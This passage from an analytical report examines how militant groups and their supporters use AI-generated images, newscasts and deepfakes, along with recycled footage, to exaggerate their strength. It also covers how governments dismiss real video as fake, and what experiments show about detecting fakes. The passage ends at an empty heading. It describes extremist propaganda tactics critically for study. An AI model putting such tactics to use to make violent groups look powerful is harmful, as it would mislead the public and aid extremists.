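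These additions exaggerate different things. The added explosion shows firepower that was not there, and a viewer who thought it was real would be deceived much as viewers of the Mexican images were. The portraits make a fighter look more glamorous, but a viewer who recognises the style is impressed rather than deceived, and the woman did take part in the operation. The picture of Zaib is an intermediate case. A leader who rides about in the open appears safe and in command. The video is some evidence that he is, but the composite is not, because its background could be anywhere.

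The most persuasive parts of the campaign did not depend on AI. A WhatsApp channel referred to Operation Herof a week before it began, so anyone following the channel saw the threat carried out. The BLA also presented its women, a married couple and a 70-year-old suicide attacker as proof that the whole Baloch community was at war, regardless of sex, class or age. People died to make that point, which is credible evidence of the group's commitment but less certain evidence of its size. A movement may send women and old men to fight because it has wide support, or because it lacks young men.

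Some of the support on TikTok was also real. Men filmed themselves recreating Zaib's motorcycle ride, and women posed with the emblem of the BLA's intelligence wing, often on beaches. Real people took part voluntarily, unlike in the reposting of Azzghim. But copying a video takes far less commitment than joining the group or hiding its fighters, and some participants may have been following a fashion.

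Pakistan's military media reported about 250 deaths, including 216 BLA fighters and 22 members of the security forces. On those figures, the group lost almost ten fighters for every soldier or police officer it killed, which is hard to reconcile with the image of unstoppable heroes. But the army had reason to report a lopsided result, since the attacks had embarrassed it.

If the army's count is right and 216 BLA fighters died, the group was able to send at least that many into a single operation, which makes it larger than an official might like to admit. It also had at least 216 fewer fighters a week later. By that count, the group was strong in January and much weaker in February, while the portraits kept circulating unchanged.

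### The Islamic State's news presenters

Supporters of the Islamic State experimented with image generators before they turned to video. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2024) published an analysis of 286 pieces of AI-generated or AI-enhanced propaganda that pro-Islamic State accounts had created or shared on platforms including Instagram and Pinterest.

In March 2024 gunmen killed more than 130 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. On 26 March a user of the Islamic State's server on Rocketchat, a messaging service, posted a bulletin in which an AI-generated presenter described the attack in Arabic as part of the group's wider war. Borgonovo (2024), in *AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts*, considered the location significant because supporters had shared AI propaganda before, but researchers had never found it inside the group's own private channels.

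An AI-generated anchorman reported in Pashto on an attack in the Afghan province of Bamiyan that killed four people, three of them Spanish tourists, on 17 May 2024, according to Myers in *IS Turns to Artificial Intelligence for Advanced Propaganda Amid Territorial Defeats*. Myers attributes the video to the Islamic State's Afghan branch itself. The Centre for Information Resilience's *ISKP* describes Khurasan TV, one producer of such newscasts, as a pro-Islamic State group and traces its videos to an invitation-only channel on the messaging service Teleguard.

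The AI-generated presenters made the group look more professional and, less directly, more permanent than it was. Regular news bulletins suggest an institution with staff and premises, like those the Islamic State had when it governed cities. The format also made small events seem larger, because a presenter can report an attack that killed four people as the latest action in a worldwide campaign.

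Few viewers would have mistaken the presenters for real journalists. DW, the German broadcaster, wrote that the Moscow bulletin "looks fake". The attacks in the bulletins were real, though, so a viewer who recognised the presenter as fake could still believe the news. Rita Katz, who runs SITE Intelligence Group, called AI a gift to terrorists in a 2024 report, according to RNZ (2024). For bulletins like these, AI mainly saved labour, because they required a script, a synthetic voice and a face, but no studio and nobody willing to appear on camera.

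### Dead leaders and borrowed audiences

By early 2026 the presenters were one of several experiments with AI. Ayad (2026) studied 500 accounts, channels and websites for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that tracks extremism. The resulting report, *Coordinating Through Chaos*, describes supporters using AI to turn written texts into audio, make newscasts and "resurrect" dead ideologues in new videos.

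One video showed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Islamic State's former leader, giving speeches again. Ayad told 404 Media that supporters had placed a "beloved leader" in a flowery meadow to pay him homage (*The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders*, 2026). Supporters know that al-Baghdadi is dead, so such videos deceive hardly anyone about the group's living leadership. They keep an admired figure present at a time when the group's current leaders are little known. The same technique could deceive people if used on a leader whose death was still in doubt.

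Most of the posts that drew large audiences in Ayad's study used real recordings. One Bengali-language supporter on Facebook gained 359,000 views in a month with eight excerpts from official videos. On Instagram, the most popular of one account's 90 videos had 77,600 views and used genuine audio of dead ideologues. Clips about ten years old drew hundreds of thousands of views on TikTok. These videos can make the group look stronger than it is because they show territory and columns of men that it has since lost.

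Supporters can also simulate popularity without AI. A pro-Islamic State news outlet on Telegram had more than 286,000 subscribers, an extraordinary number for anything linked to the group. Ayad found that the channel seemed to have started as an account about a married Muslim couple's life, and that the outlet had taken it over in October 2025, though it is unclear how. Many of the subscribers may never have chosen to follow jihadist news. Other supporters organise "battalions" to flood the comments of news organisations and governments, then publish monthly infographics of their successes. Visitors who see these comments could mistake an organised group for many unconnected people.

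### Cartoons and "slop"

ISD's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (September 2026) examines a stranger kind of support, videos that put jihadist ideologues and attackers into popular AI formats. "Slop" is internet slang for careless mass-produced AI content. The ideologues and attackers sit in a football crowd, perform viral dances or work as DJs. The most popular character is Zahran Hashim, who led the bombings that killed 269 people in Sri Lanka at Easter 2019. Over six months, the researchers found 150 such videos from 71 TikTok accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total.

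Nobody would believe that Hashim attended a football match after his death. The videos exaggerate appeal, and they do it by making killers look like celebrities. But the 5.4 million views are a poor measure of support for the Islamic State or al-Qaida, because the study divides the producers into three communities with different motives:

- "Purists" support a jihadist group and want its message to spread.
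- Members of an online fandom called Total Christian Death celebrate attacks on Christians, often as revenge for attacks on Muslims such as the Christchurch mosque shootings.
- "Shitposting slopagandists" want attention and use terrorist violence to provoke people.

The purists turn official bulletins and pictures into anime. One account posted 25 such videos between June and August 2026, and the anime versions ISD reviewed in that period drew about 137,000 views in total. That is at most about 5,500 views each, compared with an average of 36,000 for the whole collection, so the material closest to official propaganda seems to have attracted fewer people than the jokes. ISD's researchers found videos by searching for the names of attackers and following TikTok's recommendations, not by random sampling, so neither average describes jihadist content in general.

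The whole collection had only slightly more views than the single pro-army video about Kidal. Researchers and journalists who reported that view count as support for the Islamic State would make the group look stronger than it is.

The study also contains evidence of weakness. Some jihadist groups have called the use of AI an obligation but asked supporters to use it responsibly, and ISD found that younger supporters ignored this guidance completely. A group that cannot stop its admirers from turning its martyrs into dancing cartoons has little control over them, and so lacks some of the cohesion that makes a group strong.

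### Making the enemy look weak

A group can also look stronger by making its enemy look weaker. In December 2023 Abu Obeida, the spokesman of Hamas's military wing, claimed in a televised briefing that Israeli soldiers wore nappies. *AI Jihad* (Siegel, 2024) traces the insult to Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general who had said much the same about American soldiers in 2017. Soleimani's remark had little reach, while Abu Obeida's spread through TikTok, YouTube and Twitter with AI-generated pictures of soldiers in nappies, cloned voices of Israeli commanders and the hashtag #IsraeliDiaperForce.

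People judge a group's strength by comparing it with its enemy's, since they want to know who would win. Mocking the Israeli army could suggest that its soldiers were afraid and would break, even though it could not make Hamas seem to have more men or rockets. A claim of cowardice is also harder to check than a claim that an airport has burned, because Israel could not disprove it by publishing a photograph.

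Siegel thinks the pictures were obviously synthetic and spread widely partly because they were entertaining. He argues that an openly artificial image can still simplify a story into a form that people remember and share. Most viewers were therefore amused or impressed rather than deceived. The cloned voices could have misled people more easily, because a commander's apparent admission of the charge is a kind of evidence, and listeners cannot check a voice for visual errors such as extra fingers.

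It is harder to establish what difference the AI made. The claim reached a broad audience after a well-known spokesman made it on television during a war, whereas Soleimani's version had neither that occasion nor image generators to spread it. Siegel's examples show that other accounts adapted the joke, but they do not prove that Hamas produced the pictures. Anyone who opposed the Israeli campaign had a reason to share them.

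### Faces, ridicule and security

Religious objections limit what some jihadists will make. When a producer called Hisad posted AI newscasts on Rocketchat in 2024, other members objected that AI generation was haram, or forbidden. The Centre for Information Resilience notes that Sahih Bukhari, one of the most respected collections of sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad, prohibits making images of living beings.

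According to the International Center for the Study of Violent Extremism (ICSVE), some supporters complained about animated characters with recognisable facial features, and the producer obscured the presenters' faces in later releases. Other supporters wanted no human figures at all and proposed showing the Islamic State's flag instead. Blurring the presenters or replacing them with a flag removes much of the impression of a real newsroom with people in it, which made the format effective.

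The objection does not stop everyone. JNIM's official media arm published posters that depicted fighters. Supporters who depicted Hashim in a football stadium either have not heard the argument or do not care about it. It also carries little weight with separatists and cartels, whose causes are not based on scripture.

Ridicule from other jihadists may be a stronger restraint. In June 2025 *Voice of Khorasan*, the English-language magazine of the Islamic State's Afghan branch, declared learning about AI an individual religious duty for every Muslim, a category jihadists often use for defensive war. The foundation that publishes the magazine later withdrew the religious label, reportedly because other jihadist groups had mocked it, but kept the practical advice. Sara Harmouch, a terrorism researcher at George Washington University, describes the episode in Asia Times as rapid adoption followed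 by doctrinal correction.

Harmouch contrasts the two main jihadist movements. The Islamic State built its project around a caliphate it could display immediately, so it rewards whoever produces a visible effect quickly. Al-Qaida expects to outlast stronger enemies over generations and vets its messages more carefully. In 2025 the pro-al-Qaida Anaziat Foundation published six translations of Western writing on AI, cyberwar and strategy. A recurring theme was whether technology can replace human will and endurance.

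If Harmouch is right, al-Qaida's networks have less reason to fake present strength, because they claim they will still be fighting decades from now, and a generated picture of a large army does little to support that. JNIM's modest use of AI fits this reading. Although the two movements think about the technology differently, Harmouch finds that their affiliates and supporters use it for much the same practical purposes. Al-Shabaab, al-Qaida's Somali affiliate, has used AI to translate its messages, and Siegel found sympathisers of both movements using it to make clips of cartoon characters singing battle hymns, some of which had hundreds of thousands of views.

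According to Harmouch, militants close to al-Qaida have warned one another that an enemy could use deepfakes to infiltrate or steer their online conversations. A group that sends its members orders and announcements through recordings needs them to believe that a leader's voice is genuine. If its own media arm began inventing speeches, an intelligence agency could more easily pass off a forged one.

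Caution about surveillance also slows experimentation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that extensive experimentation exposes a group to infiltration and monitoring. A fighter in hiding who tries out dozens of online tools leaves traces with every company that runs one. A sympathiser abroad making jokes about a dead bomber may not think about this, and has no comrades to endanger.

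## Who made it, and real footage dismissed as fake

Online tools keep records that could identify who made a fake, and those same records make a fighter in hiding wary of using the tools. Outsiders seldom see the records, so fact-checkers and journalists usually have only the content and the accounts that posted it. That evidence seldom shows whether a group's leaders were bluffing or a stranger wanted attention.

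### Five possible makers

Attribution means establishing who made or ordered a piece of content. A fake that makes a violent group look strong could come from the group's official media arm, a member acting alone, its supporters, or someone else seeking views or political gain. It could also come from a rival state that wants to make the government fighting the group look weak.

| Maker | What would show it | What is usually missing |
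|---|---|---|
| Official media arm | First release on a channel the group has used before, with no later disavowal | The original post, once a platform has deleted the channel |
| Member acting alone | A seized phone or account records that identify the member, and proof that no commander gave an order | Both, unless police make an arrest |
| Supporter network | Accounts that have long promoted the group and link to one another | Who runs the accounts, and whether anyone directs them |
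| Opportunist | Similar posts about unrelated events, or income from views | The owner's identity and earnings |
| Rival state | Payments, staff or shared computer systems that tie accounts to a government | Platform data, leaked documents or intelligence that outsiders can check |

The channel that first released an item is often the best public evidence of who is responsible for it. JNIM's official media arm published the AI-generated posters for the April attacks in Mali, so the group is responsible for them regardless of who operated the software. A logo is much weaker evidence because it is easy to add.

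A member acting alone is the hardest of the five to prove, because investigators must show that nobody gave an order. Finding no message from a commander isn't enough, because the commander may have given the order in person. In Mexico, nobody has established who made the February images, so investigators would have to find that person before they could ask about orders.

Platforms and AI developers hold better evidence of who made an image. A platform may know which phone number opened an account and which accounts share a device. The company that runs a hosted image generator may have a record of the request. But a request typed by a cartel member does not prove that the cartel wanted the image, and developers of open-weight models have no such record.

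Finding who made a fake does not explain why it spread, because other people can pass it on as authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) studies Sudan, where the army has fought a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. In March 2024 members of the public made a fake recording in which the RSF's leader, known as Hemedti, plotted with civilian politicians. People identified the recording as AI-generated, but others, including Sudan's national television, later shared it as authentic. The makers may have meant it as satire or as a warning, but its later audience could not tell that from the recording.

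### Old and foreign footage in Balochistan

On 11 March 2025 the Baloch separatist group BLA hijacked a passenger train, the Jaffar Express, and took almost 400 people hostage. Social media users illustrated the attack with footage of other events. The fact-checking project iVerify Pakistan examined the most prominent examples in an article in the newspaper Dawn.

| What users said the video showed | What it showed | Views counted |
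|---|---|---|
| The attack on the hijacked train | A BLA bombing of the same train service in January 2022 | 891,000 |
| A BLA threat issued after the hijacking | A BLA video from May 2019 | 541,000 |
| The train on fire | A fire at a hotel and market in Karachi | 288,000 |
| A Pakistani drone killing ten captive soldiers by mistake | A Russian fighter jet passing an American drone over Syria | 162,000 |
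| An army helicopter shooting the attackers | An old recording of American helicopters firing on the Taliban | 190,000 |

The first four made the BLA look stronger or the army look incompetent, and together drew about 1.9 million views. The last one made the army look good. iVerify chose popular claims, so these totals do not show how the two kinds of falsehood compared across all social media.

The bombing video carried a genuine BLA logo because the BLA had filmed and released it three years earlier. Anyone who relied on the logo would have identified the maker correctly but mistaken the event. Fact-checkers dated the video by searching for copies of its images. They found posts from April 2022, then a longer version on a website that collects combat footage.

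Somebody altered the threat video that circulated in 2025. In the 2019 original, the BLA commander mentions an attack on a hotel in the port of Gwadar, and the 2025 version jumps at that point. The cut removed the one passage that dated the video, which suggests deliberate deception, though the many users who reposted it may have believed it.

Indian accounts shared several of these clips, and one of the accounts belonged to a person who claimed to be a sub-editor at OpIndia, a far-right Indian outlet. iVerify thought the pattern of sharing suggested an organised campaign. Indian nationalists have a personal motive to make Pakistan's army look helpless because the two countries are old enemies, and like-minded users can organise themselves. The public evidence fits political opportunists. It does not rule out involvement by the Indian state, but proving that would require evidence of payments,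 staff or shared systems, which only platforms or intelligence agencies are likely to find.

Some people exaggerated the BLA's strength while pursuing other disputes. An apparent supporter of Pakistan's governing party claimed that the opposition leader Imran Khan had ordered his party to support the BLA. In the clip the user posted as proof, a party official spoke only of inviting a Baloch human rights activist to Islamabad. The post attacked Khan, but anyone who believed it would have thought that one of the country's main parties backed the insurgents.

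In May 2025 a user on X posted a video of an ambush on a military convoy, called it a Baloch Liberation Army (BLA) strike on the Pakistani army and credited the BLA with the video. Naik (2025), in *Fact Check*, searched for still frames from it and found an Instagram post from October 2024 with the logo of Al Araby TV, a Middle Eastern broadcaster. The broadcaster's YouTube channel had the full version, from April 2024. It showed a drill that the Houthi movement had staged in Yemen to display its strength, in which it practised attacking Israeli, American and British targets.

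A video that appeared after the BLA's attacks of 31 January 2026 and made the Pakistani army look good was probably AI-generated, according to Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani organisation. It shows a soldier praising his commander, who, according to the caption, had led from the front and been shot. One soldier in the background never moves while others walk past, and the lettering on the speaker's arm patch is gibberish. Four detection models put the likelihood that the clip was fake at between 54.5 and 100 per cent.

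A logo on the clip led the fact-checkers to a Facebook page, Frontline Vlogs, with several similar videos. The page helps more with attribution than the detection scores do, because a page that posts many soldier videos looks like the work of someone seeking views. But an enthusiastic supporter of the army could also run it, and probably only Facebook knows who does.

### The dispute over Marlon

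Fact-checkers settled most of the Baloch cases by finding an older original. A dispute in Colombia over whether the man in a video was alive has been harder to settle, even though everyone knows which group published the video.

Iván Jacobo Idrobo Arredondo, known as Marlon, is the deputy of Iván Mordisco, who leads one of the largest factions of former FARC fighters and recruits still at war with the state. The authorities hold Marlon largely responsible for a bombing that killed 21 people in the south-western department of Cauca. On 20 June 2026, the day before Colombia's presidential run-off, the Defence Ministry announced that its forces had killed him, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Colombian forces kill deputy of country's most-wanted man* (2026). The armed forces later said a sniper had shot him and that his fighters had carried the body away.

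On 29 June the group released a video dated two days earlier. Semana's *Disidencias de las Farc dicen que alias Marlon no está muerto* (2026) quotes Marlon telling Colombia's insurgents that the oligarchy celebrates when revolutionaries shoot one another. El Espectador's *Comandante de Fuerzas Militares confirmó muerte de alias “Marlon” tras supuesta reaparición* (2026) reports that he appeared to be sitting at a table with a rifle and a computer, beside another armed man. He also spoke about the election of Abelardo De La Espriella, which took place after Marlon's reported death, so if the recording is genuine, he survived the raid.

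*Operación en el Naya 2026* (Osma Solano, 2026) reports that Defence Minister Pedro Sánchez, who had announced Marlon's death, later said the authorities could not fully confirm it without a body and a forensic identification, and would go on looking for him "as if he were alive". But on 2 July General Hugo López, the commander of the armed forces, said that specialists had found inconsistencies, digital alterations and signs of manipulated editing in the video. In Semana's *Fuerzas Militares insisten en que alias Marlon sí fue abatido* (2026), he guarantees that Marlon is dead.

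Semana's *¿Alias Marlon está vivo o muerto?* (2026) reports that other military sources admitted doubts about the operation, though they said the soldiers on the ground insisted they had hit their target. It also quotes an experienced officer who criticised the early announcement. The officer said the usual practice was to wait and intercept the group's communications to learn who was still speaking.

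By November De La Espriella was president, and a second video attributed to Marlon had appeared. The Cali newspaper El País reported on it on 26 November in *Reaparece alias Marlon, uno de los máximos líderes de las disidencias* (2026), writing that it would complete the proof that he had not died. On 2 December Pulzo's *Reapareció alias 'Marlon' cabecilla de las disidencias de las Farc* (2026) described a video, possibly the same one, in which he threatened soldiers with "revolutionary trials". The next day Pulzo reported in *Misterio con Alias 'Marlon', cabecilla de Farc dado por muerto* (2026) that intelligence reports indicated he was alive.

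### What the Colombian army's analysis could prove

Osma Solano gives the most detailed public account of the tests on the first video, but only names the two techniques that specialists used. These were spectrographic analysis, which charts a recording's sound frequencies over time, and waveform analysis, which charts its loudness. A sudden change in the background noise can reveal a cut or an inserted phrase. The armed forces do not appear to have published the charts, the file they tested or the specialists' names.

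As with the Azzghim videos, signs of editing alone are weak evidence of fabrication. To support the army's conclusion, the specialists would have needed to show that someone forged the passage about the election, either by cloning Marlon's voice or by joining old phrases together. In the remarks that Semana and El Espectador quoted, López did not mention AI or say which part of the recording was false.

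An example with invented numbers shows how much that detail matters. Suppose that before the video an observer gave Marlon a 25 per cent chance of being alive, and that a group is nine times as likely to release such a video if its commander is alive as if he is dead. The video should raise the estimate to 75 per cent. Suppose also that specialists would find signs of editing in 60 per cent of genuine propaganda videos and 90 per cent of forged ones. A report of such signs should lower the estimate only to 67 per cent. Proof of a cloned voice in the election passage would lower it much further. If specialists would report such proof for 2 per cent of genuine videos and 60 per cent of forged ones, the estimate would fall from 75 to 9 per cent.

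A body would have been better evidence than either side's recording. Earlier in 2026, people wondered whether Mordisco had died in a military operation in the department of Vaupés. Colombia's forensic institute identified four of the six dead and found that the other two were women, so he was not among them, according to El Cronista's *Medicina Legal confirma que Iván Mordisco no murió en el operativo militar*.

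As of early December 2026, neither the armed forces nor the new government appears to have formally withdrawn the claim that Marlon is dead. Two videos and the reported intelligence suggest that he is alive, although both videos come from the group, which has an interest in showing that its commander is alive. If he is, the army dismissed real footage as a forgery. López may have dismissed it in good faith, since the soldiers in the raid believed they had hit Marlon.

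The premature announcement also helped the group. A video of a man talking at a table costs almost nothing to make and is not normally impressive. This one became national news because officials had declared the commander dead, and it made him look as if he had outwitted the army.

### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the American law professors Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the way convincing forgeries make it easier for liars to escape responsibility for things they really did. Someone caught on camera can dismiss the recording as fake instead of explaining it, because the audience knows that software could have made it. This excuse becomes more plausible as forgery becomes more common, even when the recording is real.

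A government can make a group look weaker than it is by dismissing genuine footage as fake, such as footage of insurgents in a captured town, of dead soldiers or of a commander it claims to have killed. In Sudan, people spread rumours that Hemedti had died and claimed that footage of him was a deepfake. Mohamed treats the rumours as misinformation. Anyone who believed them would have wrongly thought that the RSF had lost its leader.

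A group can also hide its losses by claiming that the enemy faked a real video of surrendering fighters or an abandoned base, and its followers have a reason to accept that. Armed groups can deny crimes in the same way. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns trials at the International Criminal Court, describes how a commander could claim that the voice giving an unlawful order was cloned, or a militia leader could claim that a video was planted. Even if the judges reject the claim, it can help the accused, because the prosecution may need time and experts to refute it.

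Doubt about a real recording can lead to violence. In Gabon, the claim that a video of the president in good health was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024, *The Liar's Dividend*). Like Marlon's video, it was meant to prove that a leader was fit to lead.

### Experiments on false denials

Schiff and her co-authors tested whether the excuse works in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. The researchers told participants about real scandals involving politicians, then randomly assigned them to read different responses from the politician, according to EGAP's policy brief *How politicians' claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*. In some responses, the politician stressed that nobody could know what was true any more. In others, the politician blamed opponents and called on supporters to rally round.

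Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician, even among people from other parties, and worked better than silence or an apology. But they worked mainly against written reports and largely failed against video, except in one study where blaming opponents helped. The claims did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some people apparently supported a politician they still thought guilty.

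These results support fears about AI less than the term "liar's dividend" suggests. The denials worked best against text, which people could dismiss as lies long before deepfakes, and the results showed only that alleging misinformation worked at least as well as a plain denial. The difference between text and video still matters in armed conflicts because much of what the public learns about casualties and territory comes from text. A government may therefore persuade more people by denying a written report of a lost town than by denying a video of it.

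The video result may also not hold for today's wars. The experiments were published in February 2024, and video generators have improved greatly since. Participants watched American politicians, whose faces and voices many may have known, but few people could recognize a masked man in Cauca by his voice.

Some evidence comes from the war in Sudan, though the samples are small. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an authentic leaked recording of him was an AI forgery. Mohamed examined 105 of the most popular replies on X and found that 91.4 per cent expressed distrust of Ardol's statement and 1.9 per cent trusted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang, which is a less reliable argument now than it was then.

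Mohamed also examined 106 replies to an AI-generated recording of the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, discussing an attack on civilians. Of these, 82.1 per cent expressed distrust of the post and 9.4 per cent expressed trust. Commenters seldom gave AI as their reason for distrust. It made up 10.3 per cent of the themes in the distrustful replies, while distrust of the person who posted the recording made up 37 per cent. Some commenters accepted the recording as genuine and defended what al-Burhan seemed to say.

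People who judge a recording by whose side it helps will reject some fakes and some real footage. This makes the liar's dividend largest among those who already want to believe the denial, such as followers of a group or a government. But popular replies on X are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, and a reply does not always show what its author believes.

Schiff and colleagues report that fact-checking eliminated the benefit of a false denial in another of the American experiments. The scandals in those experiments were already on the public record, so fact-checkers could check the denials against it. But only the Colombian armed forces have their analysis of Marlon's first video, and independent experts cannot test the general's claim without it.

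## What audiences believe and do

Most people who saw Marlon's video or the burning airliner had no way to check it. They had a phone, some idea of events and, in parts of Jalisco, smoke outside the window. A bluff works only if people see it, believe it, raise their estimate of the group and then behave differently, and some drop out at each step. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents see a picture and 40 per cent of them believe it. If half of the believers decide the group is stronger than they had thought, and half of those change their plans, the picture has influenced 60 people.

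Experiments cover the second step best, because it is easy to ask people whether a picture is real. Much of the evidence on the other steps comes from a household survey, travel figures and interviews from Mexico after the killing of El Mencho.

### Who sees it

Mexico's statistics institute, INEGI, asks adults in 91 cities every quarter how safe they feel. Its *Encuesta Nacional de Seguridad Pública Urbana (ENSU)* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 covered 27,300 homes, and interviews began on 23 February, the day after Oseguera died. Among people who had followed news of public safety, drug trafficking or crime, 61.7 per cent got it from Facebook, 58.4 per cent from television and 54.5 per cent from conversations near home.

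A fabricated picture can influence people who never see it. Someone who hears from a neighbour that gunmen have taken the airport has no picture to check for garbled lettering. Pictures also spread among friends. Sarai Olguín, a 22-year-old student in Guadalajara, told the Associated Press that while she hid at home, friends sent her videos and photos they had found online, according to Newsday.

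Miguel Ángel Elorza, who runs the Mexican government's debunking service, said most Mexicans had relied on official channels, according to Mexico News Daily. INEGI's figures can't show whether he is right, because governments also post on Facebook and officials appear on television.

In Ipsos' *Entre la guerra global y la inseguridad local* (2026), an online poll of 500 Mexicans taken from 11 to 16 March, every respondent had heard about the violence, so the fakes could change only how bad people thought it was. They could do this more easily abroad, where people could not look outside to check. A Mexico News Daily writer said her grandmother in the United States believed the cartel was targeting Americans.

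### Telling real from fake

Older research found that people were barely better than chance (50 per cent) at telling deepfakes from real media. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5 per cent. Accuracy was 53.2 per cent for images, 57.3 per cent for video and 62.1 per cent for audio. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces and found an accuracy of 56.1 per cent. People recognised real faces more reliably than fake ones.

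In recent experiments, people distinguished AI-generated still images from real ones with 54 to about 85 per cent accuracy, and much of the difference seems to come from the choice of images. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 287,000 judgements by 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62 per cent of the time. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) deliberately used difficult pictures, and its 165 users were right 54 per cent of the time, taking an average of 7.3 seconds per picture. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised 76 per cent of AI images and 74 per cent of photographs, but accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32 to 99 per cent.

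Human viewers did best in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), judging about 85 per cent of portraits correctly. Those in their sixties judged 65.9 per cent correctly.

How well people spot the hardest fakes matters more than how well they do on average, because forgers can choose which images to post. Somebody who wants a picture of a burning airport can generate twenty and post the best one. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, had designers select clips in much the same way, then showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video, who could replay each clip as often as they liked. Viewers were right 60 per cent of the time overall and 79 per cent of the time when the software had animated a still picture. They were right only 43 per cent of the time on clips that Google's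 Veo 3 had made from a written description, though the study included only six of these.

The same viewers accepted only about 48 per cent of the genuine landscape clips as real. This kind of suspicion helps a government dismiss authentic video.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent video experiments, tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and on average classified 62.5 per cent correctly. Participants judged 63 per cent of the real clips to be real, but also 38 per cent of the AI-generated ones. They were thus only about 1.6 times as likely to judge a clip real when it was real as when it was AI-generated. For a viewer who was undecided about a clip, judging it real justifies raising the probability that it is real from 50 to 62 per cent.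 For the Veo 3 clips in Sarfraz's experiment, the ratio is about 1.1, which justifies raising the probability only to 53 per cent.

Many people overestimate their ability to tell real clips from AI-generated ones. On average, participants in the American experiment ranked themselves 13 percentile points too high. The quarter with the lowest scores got 45 per cent right but had expected 59. Overconfident participants were more willing to share clips they thought were real and less willing to share clips they thought were AI-generated. Xue and colleagues warn that this is a correlation, and that asking people about a clip's source may change whether they want to share it. The finding is still consistent with the idea that people who share fakes often have no doubt that they are real.

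Training helps a little. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US government analysts. The analysts correctly identified 72 per cent of images as real or AI-generated, and a 30-minute lesson in the typical errors of image generators added 9 points. With so few analysts, the true gain could plausibly be 3 to 15 points. Most of the gain came from mistaking fewer real photographs for fakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) argues that groups may also do better than individuals, based on a Reddit forum where users judge images together.

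It is hard to apply these scores to a crisis. Participants knew that some of the material was fake because the researchers had asked them to find it. People scrolling through their phones during a gun battle get no such warning, but residents can check a claim by, for example, calling a cousin who lives near the airport. Most of the experiments also used portraits, landscapes or everyday scenes, and none of those described here involved burning cities or armed men.

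### What people conclude about the group

These experiments measured whether people believed a picture was real or would share it, but not what they inferred from it about anyone's numbers, weapons or reach. To measure whether a bluff works, researchers would have to show some people a fake image of a convoy, others a real one and others nothing, then ask all of them how many fighters they thought the group had. Measuring agreement with a message, or willingness to join, would not show how strong people think the group is.

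INEGI's surveys in Mexico asked whether people considered it unsafe to live in their city, and did not ask about the cartel's strength either. People might say yes because the cartel seemed powerful, or because it had lost its leader and might break into warring factions. The answers still show where fear rose after 22 February and how long it lasted.

| City | Dec 2025 | Mar 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
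| Puerto Vallarta | 32.0% | 59.9% | 65.4% |
| Guadalajara | 79.2% | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Zapopan, next to Guadalajara | 54.7% | 70.8% | 54.1% |
| Tlajomulco, where Guadalajara's airport stands | 73.9% | 70.1% | 68.1% |
| Tepic, capital of Nayarit | 37.9% | 53.9% | 44.0% |
| Morelia, capital of Michoacán | 78.2% | 66.1% | 70.5% |
| All 91 cities | 63.8% | 61.5% | 59.8% |

The share of people who felt unsafe rose significantly in only six of the 91 cities between December and March. Four were in Jalisco, and the other two, Tepic and Irapuato, were in states that had reported roadblocks on the day of the killing. The pictures spread across the whole country, so if they had been enough to frighten people, fear should have risen in places the violence did not reach, but the national figure fell. The share also fell in Morelia, Michoacán, although the state had at least 20 roadblocks that morning,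 so even real violence did not always make more people say they felt unsafe.

In Tlajomulco, the change was too small to be statistically significant. Tlajomulco contains the airport, so it is a natural place to look for any lasting effect of the airliner picture, though people from the whole metropolitan area use the airport.

Puerto Vallarta is harder to interpret because it was the subject of the most popular fake, an aerial picture, and also suffered some of the worst real damage. Fear rose there by 28 points, compared with 16 in Tepic, which had no similarly famous fake. The picture may explain some of that difference, but so may the burnt cars and vandalised shops, and the survey doesn't measure how much violence each city suffered.

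Fear in Puerto Vallarta also lasted. INEGI's July report put it at 65.4 per cent in June, up from 27.3 per cent a year earlier. This fear more likely came from people seeing for themselves that a cartel could burn cars in a resort they had considered safe than from fakes. Guadalajara had famous fakes too, and its figure was back at the December level by June. Kamali and colleagues cite research showing that false information can go on influencing people after they have accepted a correction, which might explain some of the lasting fear in Puerto Vallarta.

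Other answers suggest that the public did not conclude that the state had collapsed. In March, 85.5 per cent of adults who could identify the army told INEGI that it was very or somewhat effective, although the question was about its general performance. In the Ipsos poll, 87 per cent did not expect drug trafficking and violence to decrease after Oseguera's death. They may have thought the cartel was strong, but they could equally have been drawing on experience of earlier cartels that outlived their leaders. The Ipsos panel was not a random sample of the population, and more than half of it came from the highest income bracket.

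If anything, specialists lowered their estimate of the cartel's strength. Wilson Center's *The Killing of "El Mencho"* (2026) interpreted the violence, which ended quickly, as a demonstration of reach rather than a sustainable way to deter the government. A false picture that frightened residents on Sunday apparently had little effect on these analysts' assessment once the roads were open.

### What people did

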